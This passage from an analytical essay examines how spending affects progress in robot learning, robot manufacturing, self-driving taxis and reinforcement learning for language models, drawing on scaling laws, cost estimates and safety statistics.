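| 10 mm | 2.6 times | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 3.3 times | 12,000 |
| 6 mm | 4.1 times | 39,000 |
| 5 mm | 7.2 times | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 38 times | 28 million |

Collecting 28 million demonstrations for one peg would cost about $13 million, assuming 30 seconds each and $55 an hour. Improving the system is much cheaper. For example, c was 2.35 mm with a camera on the robot's wrist and 3.85 mm without one.

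A better demonstrator helped even more. The original was a script that knew where everything was and made two extra corrections at the mouth of the hole. It nearly always succeeded, but it made different movements in situations that looked almost the same, which made it hard to imitate. A second script pushed the peg straight in. It failed about half the time at 5 mm, but the researchers kept only its successes, and c fell to 1.27 mm. If m and n stayed the same, 90% success at 4 mm would take about 250,000 demonstrations instead of 28 million.

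The study took place entirely in simulation and tested only imitation, so a robot that practises might follow a different law. The researchers ran one training run per data point, on sets such as 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, and the largest numbers in the table are extrapolated far beyond that. They also chose the value of c that made the lines straightest, with only five clearances to fit. And c isn't a limit on robots in general, because conventional factory machines insert parts with much less clearance and no demonstrations. I would trust the pattern, that robots need more data as tolerances tighten and less with better equipment, more than any particular number.

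### What the body limits

Having a skilled person steer a robot is a good way to tell whether its hardware or its software is limiting it. In *RoboDojo*, experts steering the same arms that the software controlled completed all 18 tasks every time by remote control. On a Unitree humanoid, no model that Nguyen and colleagues tested completed any of five tasks, although operators had recorded 100 good demonstrations of each on that robot. Motors and grippers therefore don't explain these failures. Sensors might explain some of them, since an operator standing beside a robot may see more than its cameras capture.

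But such tests can't reveal the jobs that hardware rules out, because researchers choose tasks that an operator can demonstrate. A two-fingered gripper can't easily roll a screw between its fingertips. A hand that can do this needs many actuators (the motors and gears that move its joints), each of which can break. If every actuator has a 1% chance of failing each month, a robot with 14 actuators has an 87% chance of getting through a month without a failure, and a robot with 100 has a 37% chance.

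It is less clear whether robots need touch sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he badly underestimated robots with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected turning a key to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence did it with vision and more demonstrations. But according to Rivière and Denain, the company's success rate averaged only about 52% across most of these challenges. Extra data may make up for a missing sensor when moderate reliability is enough, but collecting enough data for higher reliability may be very expensive.

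Batteries limit how long untethered robots can run. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, and wheeled ones for 10 to 20 hours. A bigger battery adds less running time than its size suggests, because the robot has to carry the extra weight. Suppose a robot weighs 30 kg without its battery, runs for two hours on a 5 kg battery, and uses power in proportion to total weight. Doubling the battery raises the running time to 3.5 hours, and quadrupling it to 5.6. Indoors, spending on spare batteries, or on a second robot that works while the first one charges, easily gets around the limit.

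Investment also lowers hardware prices by funding larger orders. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000, with perhaps 10,000 made a year, and assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as happened with solar panels. Reaching $20,000 would then take about 7 doublings, to roughly 1.5 million robots a year. Other industries saw cuts of 5% to 40% per doubling. At 40%, about 90,000 robots a year would be enough, while at 5% it would take over 30 doublings, which isn't feasible. But Unitree already sells a small humanoid for $13,500 and 1X sells one for $20,000, so price isn't the only obstacle to using robots in kitchens.

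### How fast factories could build robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that output was doubling every six months. That total is close to the 18,000 that Bank of America had predicted, as reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. Manufacturers also built 81,000 four-legged robots, with output doubling every ten months, and 570,000 robot arms, with output doubling about every eight years. The humanoid trend is the least reliable because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity.

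Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, so that demand is nearly unlimited and money is no constraint. Their first estimate of output three years later is based on past surges in demand. American fighter-plane production, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Applied to robots, this gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

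The second way is to count factories and parts. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Nearly all parts are plentiful except precision reducers, the gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for turning force. The world makes about 3 million of the planetary type a year. A humanoid needs six, so the present supply would be enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if no other industry used any. Reducer factories can expand, so Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. The parts count deserves more weight than the wartime comparison because it identifies what would run out. But it assumes simple hands. Tesla's design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and hands that complex could triple the demand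 for reducers, which would cut today's ceiling to about 170,000 humanoids a year.

Factory capacity isn't what limits robot production today. Agility Robotics has a plant in Oregon that can build over 10,000 robots a year, according to IEEE Spectrum, but Denain and Rivière put its output at 150 to 500. Investors could shorten the later wait by building reducer factories now, but those factories would sit idle if the software came late. Both estimates also leave out robots that build robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a later stage in which robots replace human labour in factories entirely and growth becomes much faster.

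### Data from robots at work

Revenue from working robots could pay for their training data. Engineers use the robots' recordings to train a better model, the improved robots attract more customers, and the larger fleet records more data. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) propose, so far only as a hypothesis, that errors on related future tasks fall as a power law in the amount of experience a robot can still use.

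There are already enough robots to start. If the 16,000 humanoids built in 2025 each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would record 32 million hours, more than twice the 14 million that the straight-line estimate for a 95% reliable robot required. What they lack is paid work. Suppose each success earns v, each failure costs h, and each attempt costs k to run. A robot that succeeds with probability p covers its costs only if

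p > (h + k)/(v + h)

Say a robot earns 10 cents for each item it puts away and costs 3 cents per attempt. In a warehouse, where a failure means 50 cents of a worker's time, it has to succeed 88% of the time. In a kitchen, where a failure might mean a broken glass and $5 of damage and cleaning, it has to succeed 98.6% of the time. (Driving fleets could start earlier because people bought the cars to drive themselves.)

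Companies can make up for unreliable robots with remote operators who take over when a robot gets stuck. Loki Robotics, which makes cleaning robots, says it ran eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months and that many unusual situations needed an operator. Rescues make failures less disruptive and produce recordings of recovery from mistakes, which are scarce. One operator per robot at $25 an hour would cost $50 million a year for a fleet of 1,000. A well-funded start-up could afford that, so paying for operators is one way investment could plausibly bring robots forward by years.

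However, customers pay first for repetitive jobs where errors do little damage, such as folding towels. To learn about kitchens, a company has to put robots in them and pay for whatever the robots break, such as glasses.

### Trials in parallel and in sequence

Even measuring a robot's reliability takes time. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 95% of the time, testers need to see 59 successes in a row, because a less reliable robot would have less than a 5% chance of such a run. Showing that the failure rate is half as high takes about twice as many trials.

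| Reliability to show | Successes in a row | Robot time, at three minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 150 hours |

Published tests are usually much shorter. Nguyen and colleagues ran 25 trials per task, and even a perfect score in 25 trials is compatible with a true success rate of 89%. Activant Capital mentions GEN-1's 86 successful T-shirts in a row alongside Generalist's claim of 99% average success, but that run rules out only success rates below about 97%.

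People have to set up each trial, watch it, score it and put everything back. Nguyen and colleagues ran about 13,900 trials in 41 days across two sets of tests, with up to 30 full-time operators. If all 30 worked every day, each handled about 11 a day. Paying staff makes the work dependable. RoboArena, where DreamZero did well, relies on volunteers, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. Choosing carefully which systems to compare also reduces the number of trials. When Nguyen and colleagues chose the most informative pairs, they got close to their final ranking in 400 to 500 comparisons, compared with about 1,000 for random pairs.

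A hundred robots of the same version can fold shirts, visit different homes or practise with the same model at the same time, and a company can test several designs side by side. But engineers have to test successive versions one after another, because they can't see what a repaired robot will get wrong until they have repaired it. Wear also takes time to appear, and a thousand robots running for a month won't reveal a gear that fails after ten months.

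If development takes R rounds, each with n trials of length t shared among M robots, plus a fixed time F for finding the fault, fixing it and retraining, the total time is

T = R·(n·t/M + F)

Suppose each of 30 rounds needs 3,000 three-minute trials and a week of repairs, and each robot runs 50 hours a week. One robot takes 120 weeks, ten take 39 and a hundred take 31. Adding robots can't bring the total below 30 weeks, because the repairs alone take that long. Once the trials take up little of the total time, more money helps only if it shortens the repairs or reduces the number of rounds, for example by letting several teams try different fixes at once.

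Each round of trials also takes longer as a robot learns more skills, because retraining it to fix one skill can spoil another, so engineers have to recheck them all. This is part of what Nie and colleagues call the retraining tax. Checking 100 skills to 99% takes about 1,500 robot-hours each time. Nie and colleagues avoid this by leaving the model unchanged and storing each new skill separately, for GPT-6 Astra to select and combine. Their system succeeded 99.9% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks. They still begin with human demonstrations, partly because trial and error on a real robot takes many steps in sequence and can be dangerous.

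Simulation could replace many physical trials. *RoboLab* (2026) ranked four robot models in the same order as RoboArena's tests on real robots, though a random ordering of four models would match one time in 24. *MESA* (2026) also found broadly similar rankings in simulation and on real robots, but only after training the models on its own simulated data. Models trained on real robots succeeded too rarely in the simulator to be ranked. Such a simulator can help researchers choose a training method, but it can't yet check the robot they intend to ship.

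Learned world models might do better. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model predicted the success rates of six robot models very closely, with a correlation of 0.983 across 540 trials. But the researchers gave the world model the full sequence of actions for each trial, whereas a robot normally chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. If those sequences came from real runs, a robot had already carried out the trials that the world model was meant to replace.

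## Self-driving cars as a test case

Driving is the one physical skill that companies have already spent tens of billions of dollars trying to automate. The record covers more than twenty years and includes promises tied to specific dates, so it gives some idea of what the money achieved.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had paid for a self-driving land vehicle in the 1980s, but the modern industry grew out of three competitions it held between 2004 and 2007. In the first, no vehicle got further than about 7 miles along a course of roughly 140 miles across the Mojave Desert. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six finished a course laid out as city streets with other traffic. Google hired several leading competitors and started its own project in 2009.

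Google had spent about $1.1 billion on its self-driving car project by the end of 2015, according to court filings that IEEE Spectrum reported in 2017. In October 2015, one of its cars carried a blind man alone through Austin, Texas. The project, later renamed Waymo, took another five years to open a driverless taxi service to the public, in Phoenix in October 2020.

The Information, a technology news site, estimated in 2020 that about 30 companies had spent $16 billion on self-driving cars. In 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek cited a McKinsey estimate that the industry had raised about $100 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts money spent by the main developers and the second counts money raised across the industry. Even the larger figure is less than half the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026.

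### What companies promised and what they built

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began taxi rides without safety staff in 2026 |
| Ford, 2016: a driverless car for ride-hailing, in high volume, by 2021 | Ford gave up the project in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 |
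| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production from 2020, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo gave about 71,000 paid rides a day in March 2026 |

Several of the best-funded companies never built a lasting self-driving service. Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, handed its self-driving unit to another developer in 2020. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

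Waymo kept going, and its service grew quickly. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, and suggests that at this rate Waymo would probably reach a million by early 2026. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports half that number in March 2026, with 500,000 paid rides a week in ten cities. By September Waymo had more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

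Growth has been slower in California, where the regulator publishes ride counts. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above April's peak. In the third quarter, its cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a rider.

Tesla started later, in Austin in June 2025, with safety staff in its cars. Musk had told investors that the service would reach half of the US population by the end of that year, but it fell far short. By 3 September 2026, Tesla's cars had driven a million miles without a monitor on board, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). By November the service ran day and night in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), while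 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carried a monitor. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports 1,507 Tesla vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas and 1,321 for Waymo, but a registered car may not be carrying passengers.

In China, the technology company Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, six months after Waymo reached that number. Pony.ai and WeRide also run paid services there.

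### How safe the cars are

The best independent figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Human drivers don't report about half of their crashes to the police, while federal rules made self-driving companies report almost any contact, so IIHS researchers first had to make the counts comparable. They reviewed 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged that only 22% would have been reported to the police if a person had been driving, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

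TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars crashed 1.28 times per million miles, compared with 4.06 times for people driving in the same four cities in the same years. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, and its injury-crash rate was 81% lower. Because Waymo had only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%, allowing for chance alone. The result varied widely by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Only Waymo volunteered its mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate a rate for any other company.

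Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles to June 2026. Its analysts compared the cars with people driving in the same areas, left out freeways and added an estimate of injury crashes that people don't report. They couldn't adjust for some factors, such as the time of day, and it rarely snows in the cities they covered, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*.

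Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles for fatal crashes to be judged separately. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills fewer people per mile than human drivers. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. According to *Data*, an Arizona newspaper report, a motorcyclist ran into the back of the Waymo and another car then hit him.

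The evidence on Tesla is much more limited. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counts nine crashes in about 500,000 miles in 2025, all with a monitor in the car, and estimates that human drivers crash about once in 200,000 miles. But the nine include a collision with an animal and one in a parking lot. If only 22% were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla's rate would be one in about 250,000 miles, almost the same as the human rate that IIHS found. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because in 2025 regulators stopped requiring reports of some of the most trivial incidents.

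Tesla's own first safety report looks better. According to a brief on the Chinese site DoNews, it covers 3.1 million miles up to 18 October 2026 with no injuries, whereas human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over that distance. But the total includes California, so some of those miles may have been driven with a monitor on board. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the company, argues from federal reports that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than the miles driven.

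### Why the last steps took so long

Most driving is easy, so a car that handles only common situations can give an impressive demonstration. But a driverless taxi also has to handle rare ones. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Its software normally pulled over after a collision, which was sensible in nearly every other case. California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks.

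Rare situations slow progress because the rarer a problem is, the more driving it takes to find. Suppose the most common kind of problem occurs c times per mile, and the k-th most common kind c/k² times per mile. After engineers have dealt with the K most common kinds, about c/K failures per mile remain, and a car has to drive about K²/c miles to meet the K-th kind once. Cutting the failure rate tenfold therefore means dealing with ten times as many kinds of problem and driving a hundred times as far to find them. If c is 0.1, going from one failure per 1,000 miles to one per 100,000 raises the necessary driving from 100,000 miles to a billion.

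Nobody knows the real frequencies, but Waymo's cars have fewer than one police-reportable crash per 100,000 miles after far less than a billion driverless miles. They didn't have to encounter every kind of trouble on the road first, because engineers can vary known situations in simulation, and a cautiously programmed car can often slow down or stop when it can't interpret a scene. Waymo's cars can also request remote help. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides.

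Rare situations still hold Waymo back. In May 2026 it stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities because of problems around construction sites, and didn't resume until the end of July. Federal agencies have also investigated how its cars behave around school buses.

### What learned models changed

In early self-driving systems, software trained on examples recognised cars and pedestrians, but engineers wrote many of the rules for how the car should respond to them. Each unusual situation could require a new rule, which could interfere with the old ones. Companies have since replaced more and more of these rules with models trained on recorded driving. Such a model can sometimes handle a situation that no engineer thought of, because its training data included something similar.

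Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, tested how much this approach improves with scale. They work at Waymo and used roughly 500,000 hours of its driving data (447,000 by their more detailed count), all recorded with a person at the wheel. Their models take in five seconds of road layout, traffic lights and the movements of nearby road users, then predict what eight of those road users will do over the next eleven seconds. Each model predicts a sequence of small movements, much as a language model predicts a sequence of pieces of words.

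They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on seven compute budgets. The lowest prediction error, L, at each budget followed a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = a·C^b + L∞

Here C is the training compute, b is negative, and L∞ is the error that more compute cannot remove. This error might reflect how unpredictable people are, but Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limited data and the simplified view of the road contributed.

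Baniodeh and colleagues also worked out how best to divide each compute budget between model size and data. As compute (C) increased, the best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best amount of data as C^0.44, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as much data. They summarize this by saying that model size should grow about 1.5 times as fast as data. The best driving models were still about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same compute, and needed far more examples for their size. The researchers think part of the reason may be that most driving is uneventful, such as going straight. Small models are useful in a car because it has to react quickly.

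A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better driving, so the researchers also let the models drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car crashed or if it covered a much longer or shorter distance than a human driver had. Failures fell as compute rose, following a similar pattern to prediction error. This is encouraging for robot builders, who often have to judge a model by its prediction error. But the models covered too small a range of compute to establish a power law for failures, and the test mainly measured how closely the models copied people.

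Other driving models have stopped improving with much less data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that imitation models in a different simulator levelled off after about 20,000 driving scenes, whereas Waymo used 59.8 million short recordings.

Waymo's driving data also cost far less than its engineers, custom sensors and years of testing. At $25 an hour, paying one driver for 447,000 hours would cost about $11 million. Waymo picked these recordings from a larger collection, which cost more, and it also had to pay for the cars, but driving data can still account for only a small part of the billions that companies spent.

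### Did the money bring driverless taxis forward?

The missed forecasts are good evidence that companies couldn't produce a driverless taxi by a chosen date just by spending more. Ford, General Motors and Uber had money, capable engineers and a strong commercial reason to hurry, and they still missed their target dates. If progress depended on understanding rare situations or on better learning methods, hiring another thousand engineers in 2017 might not have helped much.

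But a missed forecast shows only that the forecast was too optimistic. The production function from earlier gives a rough estimate of how much longer the work would have taken with less money. Google spent about $160 million a year from 2009 to 2015. Suppose it then spent about $1 billion a year until the Phoenix service opened in 2020, which is a guess because its parent company, Alphabet, doesn't publish Waymo's costs. With λ at 0.5, keeping to the earlier budget would have delayed the opening by nearly eight years, to 2028. The delay would have been about three years with λ at 0.25, and zero with λ at zero.

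Pony.ai is close to a real example of the smaller effort. It raised roughly $1.3 billion before it went public in 2024, about an eighth of what General Motors spent on Cruise. By then it was charging for driverless rides, having started within about four years of Waymo. But Pony.ai could learn from what Waymo and others had done, hire people they had trained and buy sensors whose prices had fallen. Without the larger companies it would probably have taken longer, so the four-year gap may understate what their spending achieved.

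Progress elsewhere in AI, however, suggests that much of the early spending may have saved little time. Waymo's newer models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 for translating text. If such methods made reliable driving possible, a company that had kept its team small until they appeared could have caught up quickly. One test would be to train a modern system only on the driving data that Google had in 2015, then measure how often it fails on difficult roads. If it did nearly as well as today's cars, the later driving data would have mattered little. Waymo could also publish its yearly spending beside its failure rate on a fixed set of difficult situations, which would show whether progress sped up when spending rose.

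The spending probably brought driverless taxis forward by a few years. It's hard to see how a small team could have built the sensors, tested the cars and shown that they were safe by 2020. But the effect was much smaller than investors expected, and judging by the money that went to Argo AI and Cruise, much of the spending seems to have duplicated work at other companies.

### Why a kitchen is different

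A self-driving car has one task, which is to reach a place without hitting anything. It controls little more than steering, acceleration and braking, and it normally touches only the road. A household robot has to touch things all day, and each new object or task can require different movements. Car makers were already building tens of millions of vehicles a year, so Waymo could buy Jaguars and add sensors and computers to them. Robot builders still have to develop capable, durable hands.

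Driving data is also easier to collect, because a recording car captures how other people drive on every trip, at no extra cost. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained models without the recording car's own movements, ten miles of watching other road users improved the models as much as two to three miles of direct demonstration. A household robot would see far fewer people doing the tasks it has to learn.

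A kitchen robot has a large advantage over a self-driving car because its mistakes usually do less harm. If about 4 in 100 Waymo rides need remote help, about 96 in 100 don't, which is close to the 95% success rate set earlier for a kitchen robot. Waymo could open a service at that level because its cars nearly always stop safely when they need help. An owner might put up with a robot that drops a plate one time in twenty, so a company could sell it long before it was as dependable as a car has to be.

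Robot builders also start with learning methods that nobody had in 2009. They may therefore avoid some of the years car companies spent writing rules by hand, though they still have to find out what goes wrong in real homes.

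## Learning from experience: what spending can speed up

A robot has to try things in real homes and learn from the results to find out what goes wrong there. Silver and Sutton (2025) expect AI in general to move toward learning from experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predict that the data from systems' own actions will eventually far exceed the data people have recorded.

One of their examples is a health assistant connected to a user's fitness tracker. It would learn from a stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas today's chatbots carry little over from one conversation to the next. It would read sensors and act through software as well as talk. Its reward would come from measured results, such as resting heart rate and hours of sleep. A person who scores advice before anyone has followed it can't reward advice that is better than they realise. The assistant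 would also plan by predicting the effects of its actions, perhaps using computation that doesn't resemble human language.

Silver and Sutton argue that AI needs this change because human data is running out. They think developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the data in mathematics, coding and science that could improve a strong system. Human data also can't contain discoveries nobody has made. Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks every step.

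The claim about scarcity has some support. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that language models would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. But developers can reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as training on new text. In robotics the claim is plainly premature, because the largest sets of human recordings grew a hundredfold in 22 months and were still improving robots. Even AlphaProof needed human proofs to start from. The argument about discoveries is stronger, since a checker can confirm a proof that nobody has written before.

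### Where chips buy trials

Money buys experience most directly when a trial is fast, can restart from the same position and ends in a result that a computer can check. Games, formal proofs and programming problems with tests meet these conditions. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how language models improve with practice on problems of this kind. In their longest run, which took 100,000 chip-hours, the model made at least 15 million attempts at maths problems. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, each attempt cost less than 3 cents. If a robot took two minutes to fold a shirt, the wages of an attendant paid $25 an hour would add 83 cents to the cost of each attempt.

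Companies also have to pay for the environments in which models practise. A training environment combines a task, a place to work on it and a program that scores the result. For example, a model may have to fix a fault in a copy of some software, with tests that show whether the fault is gone. In September 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) attributes much of the likely recent progress in reinforcement learning to better and more varied environments, but this judgement is not based on measurements.

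In a small experiment reported in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Qwen, a Chinese language model, on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. The added problems made the second version better at coding, but not better at everything. If that holds more widely, a company has to buy environments for each field where it wants better results, and environments for office software would do little to improve a robot.

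### Ceilings on reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues found that a model's success rate rises along an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 2, close to the value in one of the paper's comparisons, a tenth of C_mid achieves 1% of the possible gain, C_mid achieves 50%, and ten times C_mid achieves 99%. Another tenfold increase would add less than 1% of the possible gain.

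The researchers, who call their method ScaleRL, fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, and it predicted the second half closely. A company could use this approach to stop poor runs early and get more from its spending. Some methods that looked better on small budgets levelled off at lower performance.

Several changes raised the ceiling itself. Calculating the model's final outputs with more precise numbers lifted A from 52% to 61% in an early version of the method, but made little difference to the same model once the other improvements were in place. Letting the model write longer solutions slowed its progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model passed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some of these changes cost almost nothing, but larger models and longer solutions need more chips, so more spending may still improve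 results after one method reaches its ceiling.

It is hard to tell in advance where a ceiling lies. Meta, which makes the Muse Spark model, has reported a simpler pattern in which the training score rises by a constant amount each time the number of training steps is multiplied by a given factor. Cheng and colleagues fitted both this pattern and the S-shaped curve to their own runs, then trained for almost twice as long to see which predicted better. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the original range. Beyond it, the maths-only model followed Meta's pattern more closely, while the model that also practised coding levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicts. Forecasts were reliable for maths but less so for coding and planning. The test also covered only about a doubling of training, which is a short extrapolation when budgets grow tenfold.

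Developers have been able to afford large increases in reinforcement learning compute so far because they started from a low base. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 3.75% as much compute for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero as for its pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learned from text. If pretraining compute stays fixed, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises total compute by about a third. A second tenfold increase multiplies the new total by about 3.5, and a third multiplies it again by about eight.

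### At most one bit per attempt

A language model that learns from text finds out after every word-piece how good its prediction was. One that learns by trial may write tens of thousands of word-pieces before it gets a single pass or fail. The philosopher Toby Ord works out the consequences in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the university's AI Governance Initiative. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its result carries this many bits of information:

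H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

An attempt carries at most one bit of information, when the success rate p is 0.5. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, it carries only 0.08 bits, because the result is rarely surprising. A robot that already works 99% of the time therefore learns little from most of its attempts.

Ord estimates that ordinary text supplies about 3 bits of information per word-piece for most of training. A pass-or-fail result supplies at most one bit for a whole attempt. That is at most 0.0001 bits per word-piece for an attempt of 10,000 word-pieces, and at most a millionth of a bit for an attempt of a million, about three million times less than text. As AI companies train systems on longer tasks, the information they get per unit of compute keeps falling. *STRIDE* (2026) points out that a pass or fail also can't show which step went wrong.

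In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord concludes from OpenAI's published charts that giving a model 100 times as much compute to answer questions improves results as much as giving it 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies that the estimate depends on a few points read off charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and that better methods could change it. ScaleRL's results rose more than twice as steeply with compute as those of an older method, though it used far less compute than OpenAI did. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute produced twice the gain Ord estimated, his figure of 10,000 would fall to 100.

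Scarce information can't fully explain the weak returns. If reinforcement learning always gave a ten-thousandth as much information as text, a company would need 10,000 times the compute to reach a given level, but the next tenfold increase in compute would still improve results as much as it would with text. The gains shrink only if the information per unit of compute keeps falling, as it does when attempts get longer.

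*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, accepts Ord's arithmetic but argues that some bits are far more useful than others. Most of the information in text concerns details such as exact wording, whereas a pass-or-fail result concerns only the task. This would explain why reinforcement learning can bring strong gains within ten updates. It would also explain why models improve less when they learn by copying their own successful attempts word by word, even though copying supplies many more bits.

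On this view, a few well-aimed bits are enough only if the model is already close to a solution. A model that never succeeds gets no useful signal, so it needs a great deal of pretraining first. A robot that never gets a key into a lock, for example, won't learn to do it from passes and fails alone. Cheng and colleagues' results partly fit this account. They compared the approaches Qwen took in 16 responses to each of 240 questions, before and after reinforcement learning. The average number of different approaches to a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, so the training mostly made the model favour some methods it already had. But 12.7% of the later responses took an approach that was missing from the original 16. The model may have invented those approaches, or it may have used them too rarely before for 16 tries to show them. If pretraining has to come first, spending on human data and spending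 on experience depend on each other.

Richer feedback can make each attempt more useful. When a program crashes, the computer usually reports the error and the line that caused it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, gave a model this report and had it reassess its failed attempt one word-piece at a time. Where the report changed the model's choices, training shifted the original model toward the new ones. On a set of programming problems, this raised the success rate from 41.2% to 48.8% and matched the older method's final result with a quarter as many attempts. The method also helped when the feedback was only a score, because the model could compare failed attempts with successful ones. The comparison used a fairly small model, but the gains grew with model size.

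An older remedy is to learn a value function, V(s), which predicts the total future reward from situation s. After each action, the system compares its earlier prediction with what it now expects:

δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation and γ discounts later rewards as before. If a robot picks up a shirt badly, V drops at once and δ is negative, long before the fold fails. The robot therefore gets feedback at every step, though the feedback is only as accurate as the predictions. Silver and Sutton want to revive such methods, but according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, developers have tried them on language models and found that they do worse than simpler ones.

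### When results take a month

Some results take a long time to arrive however many chips a company has. If a learner has to wait a month to see the outcome of a decision, it gets 12 successive rounds a year. A thousand copies can run at once, but each still has to wait a month. This delay adds a month to every round in the earlier formula for robot development, and extra robots can't remove it.

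Parallel copies help when results are noisy. To tell reliably whether a change raised a success rate from 50% to 55%, a company needs about 1,600 attempts with each version. At one attempt a month, a single copy would take over 260 years to make all 3,200 attempts, while 3,200 copies would take a month.

Extra copies help less when each decision depends on the last. Suppose a plan has 12 choices in order, each with ten options and only one right answer, and the learner must wait a month to see how far each copy got before its first wrong choice. With ten copies, it can try every option for the next choice and settle one choice a month. With a hundred, it can try every combination of the next two choices and settle two a month.

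| Copies | Choices settled each month | Time to settle all 12 |
|---|---|---|
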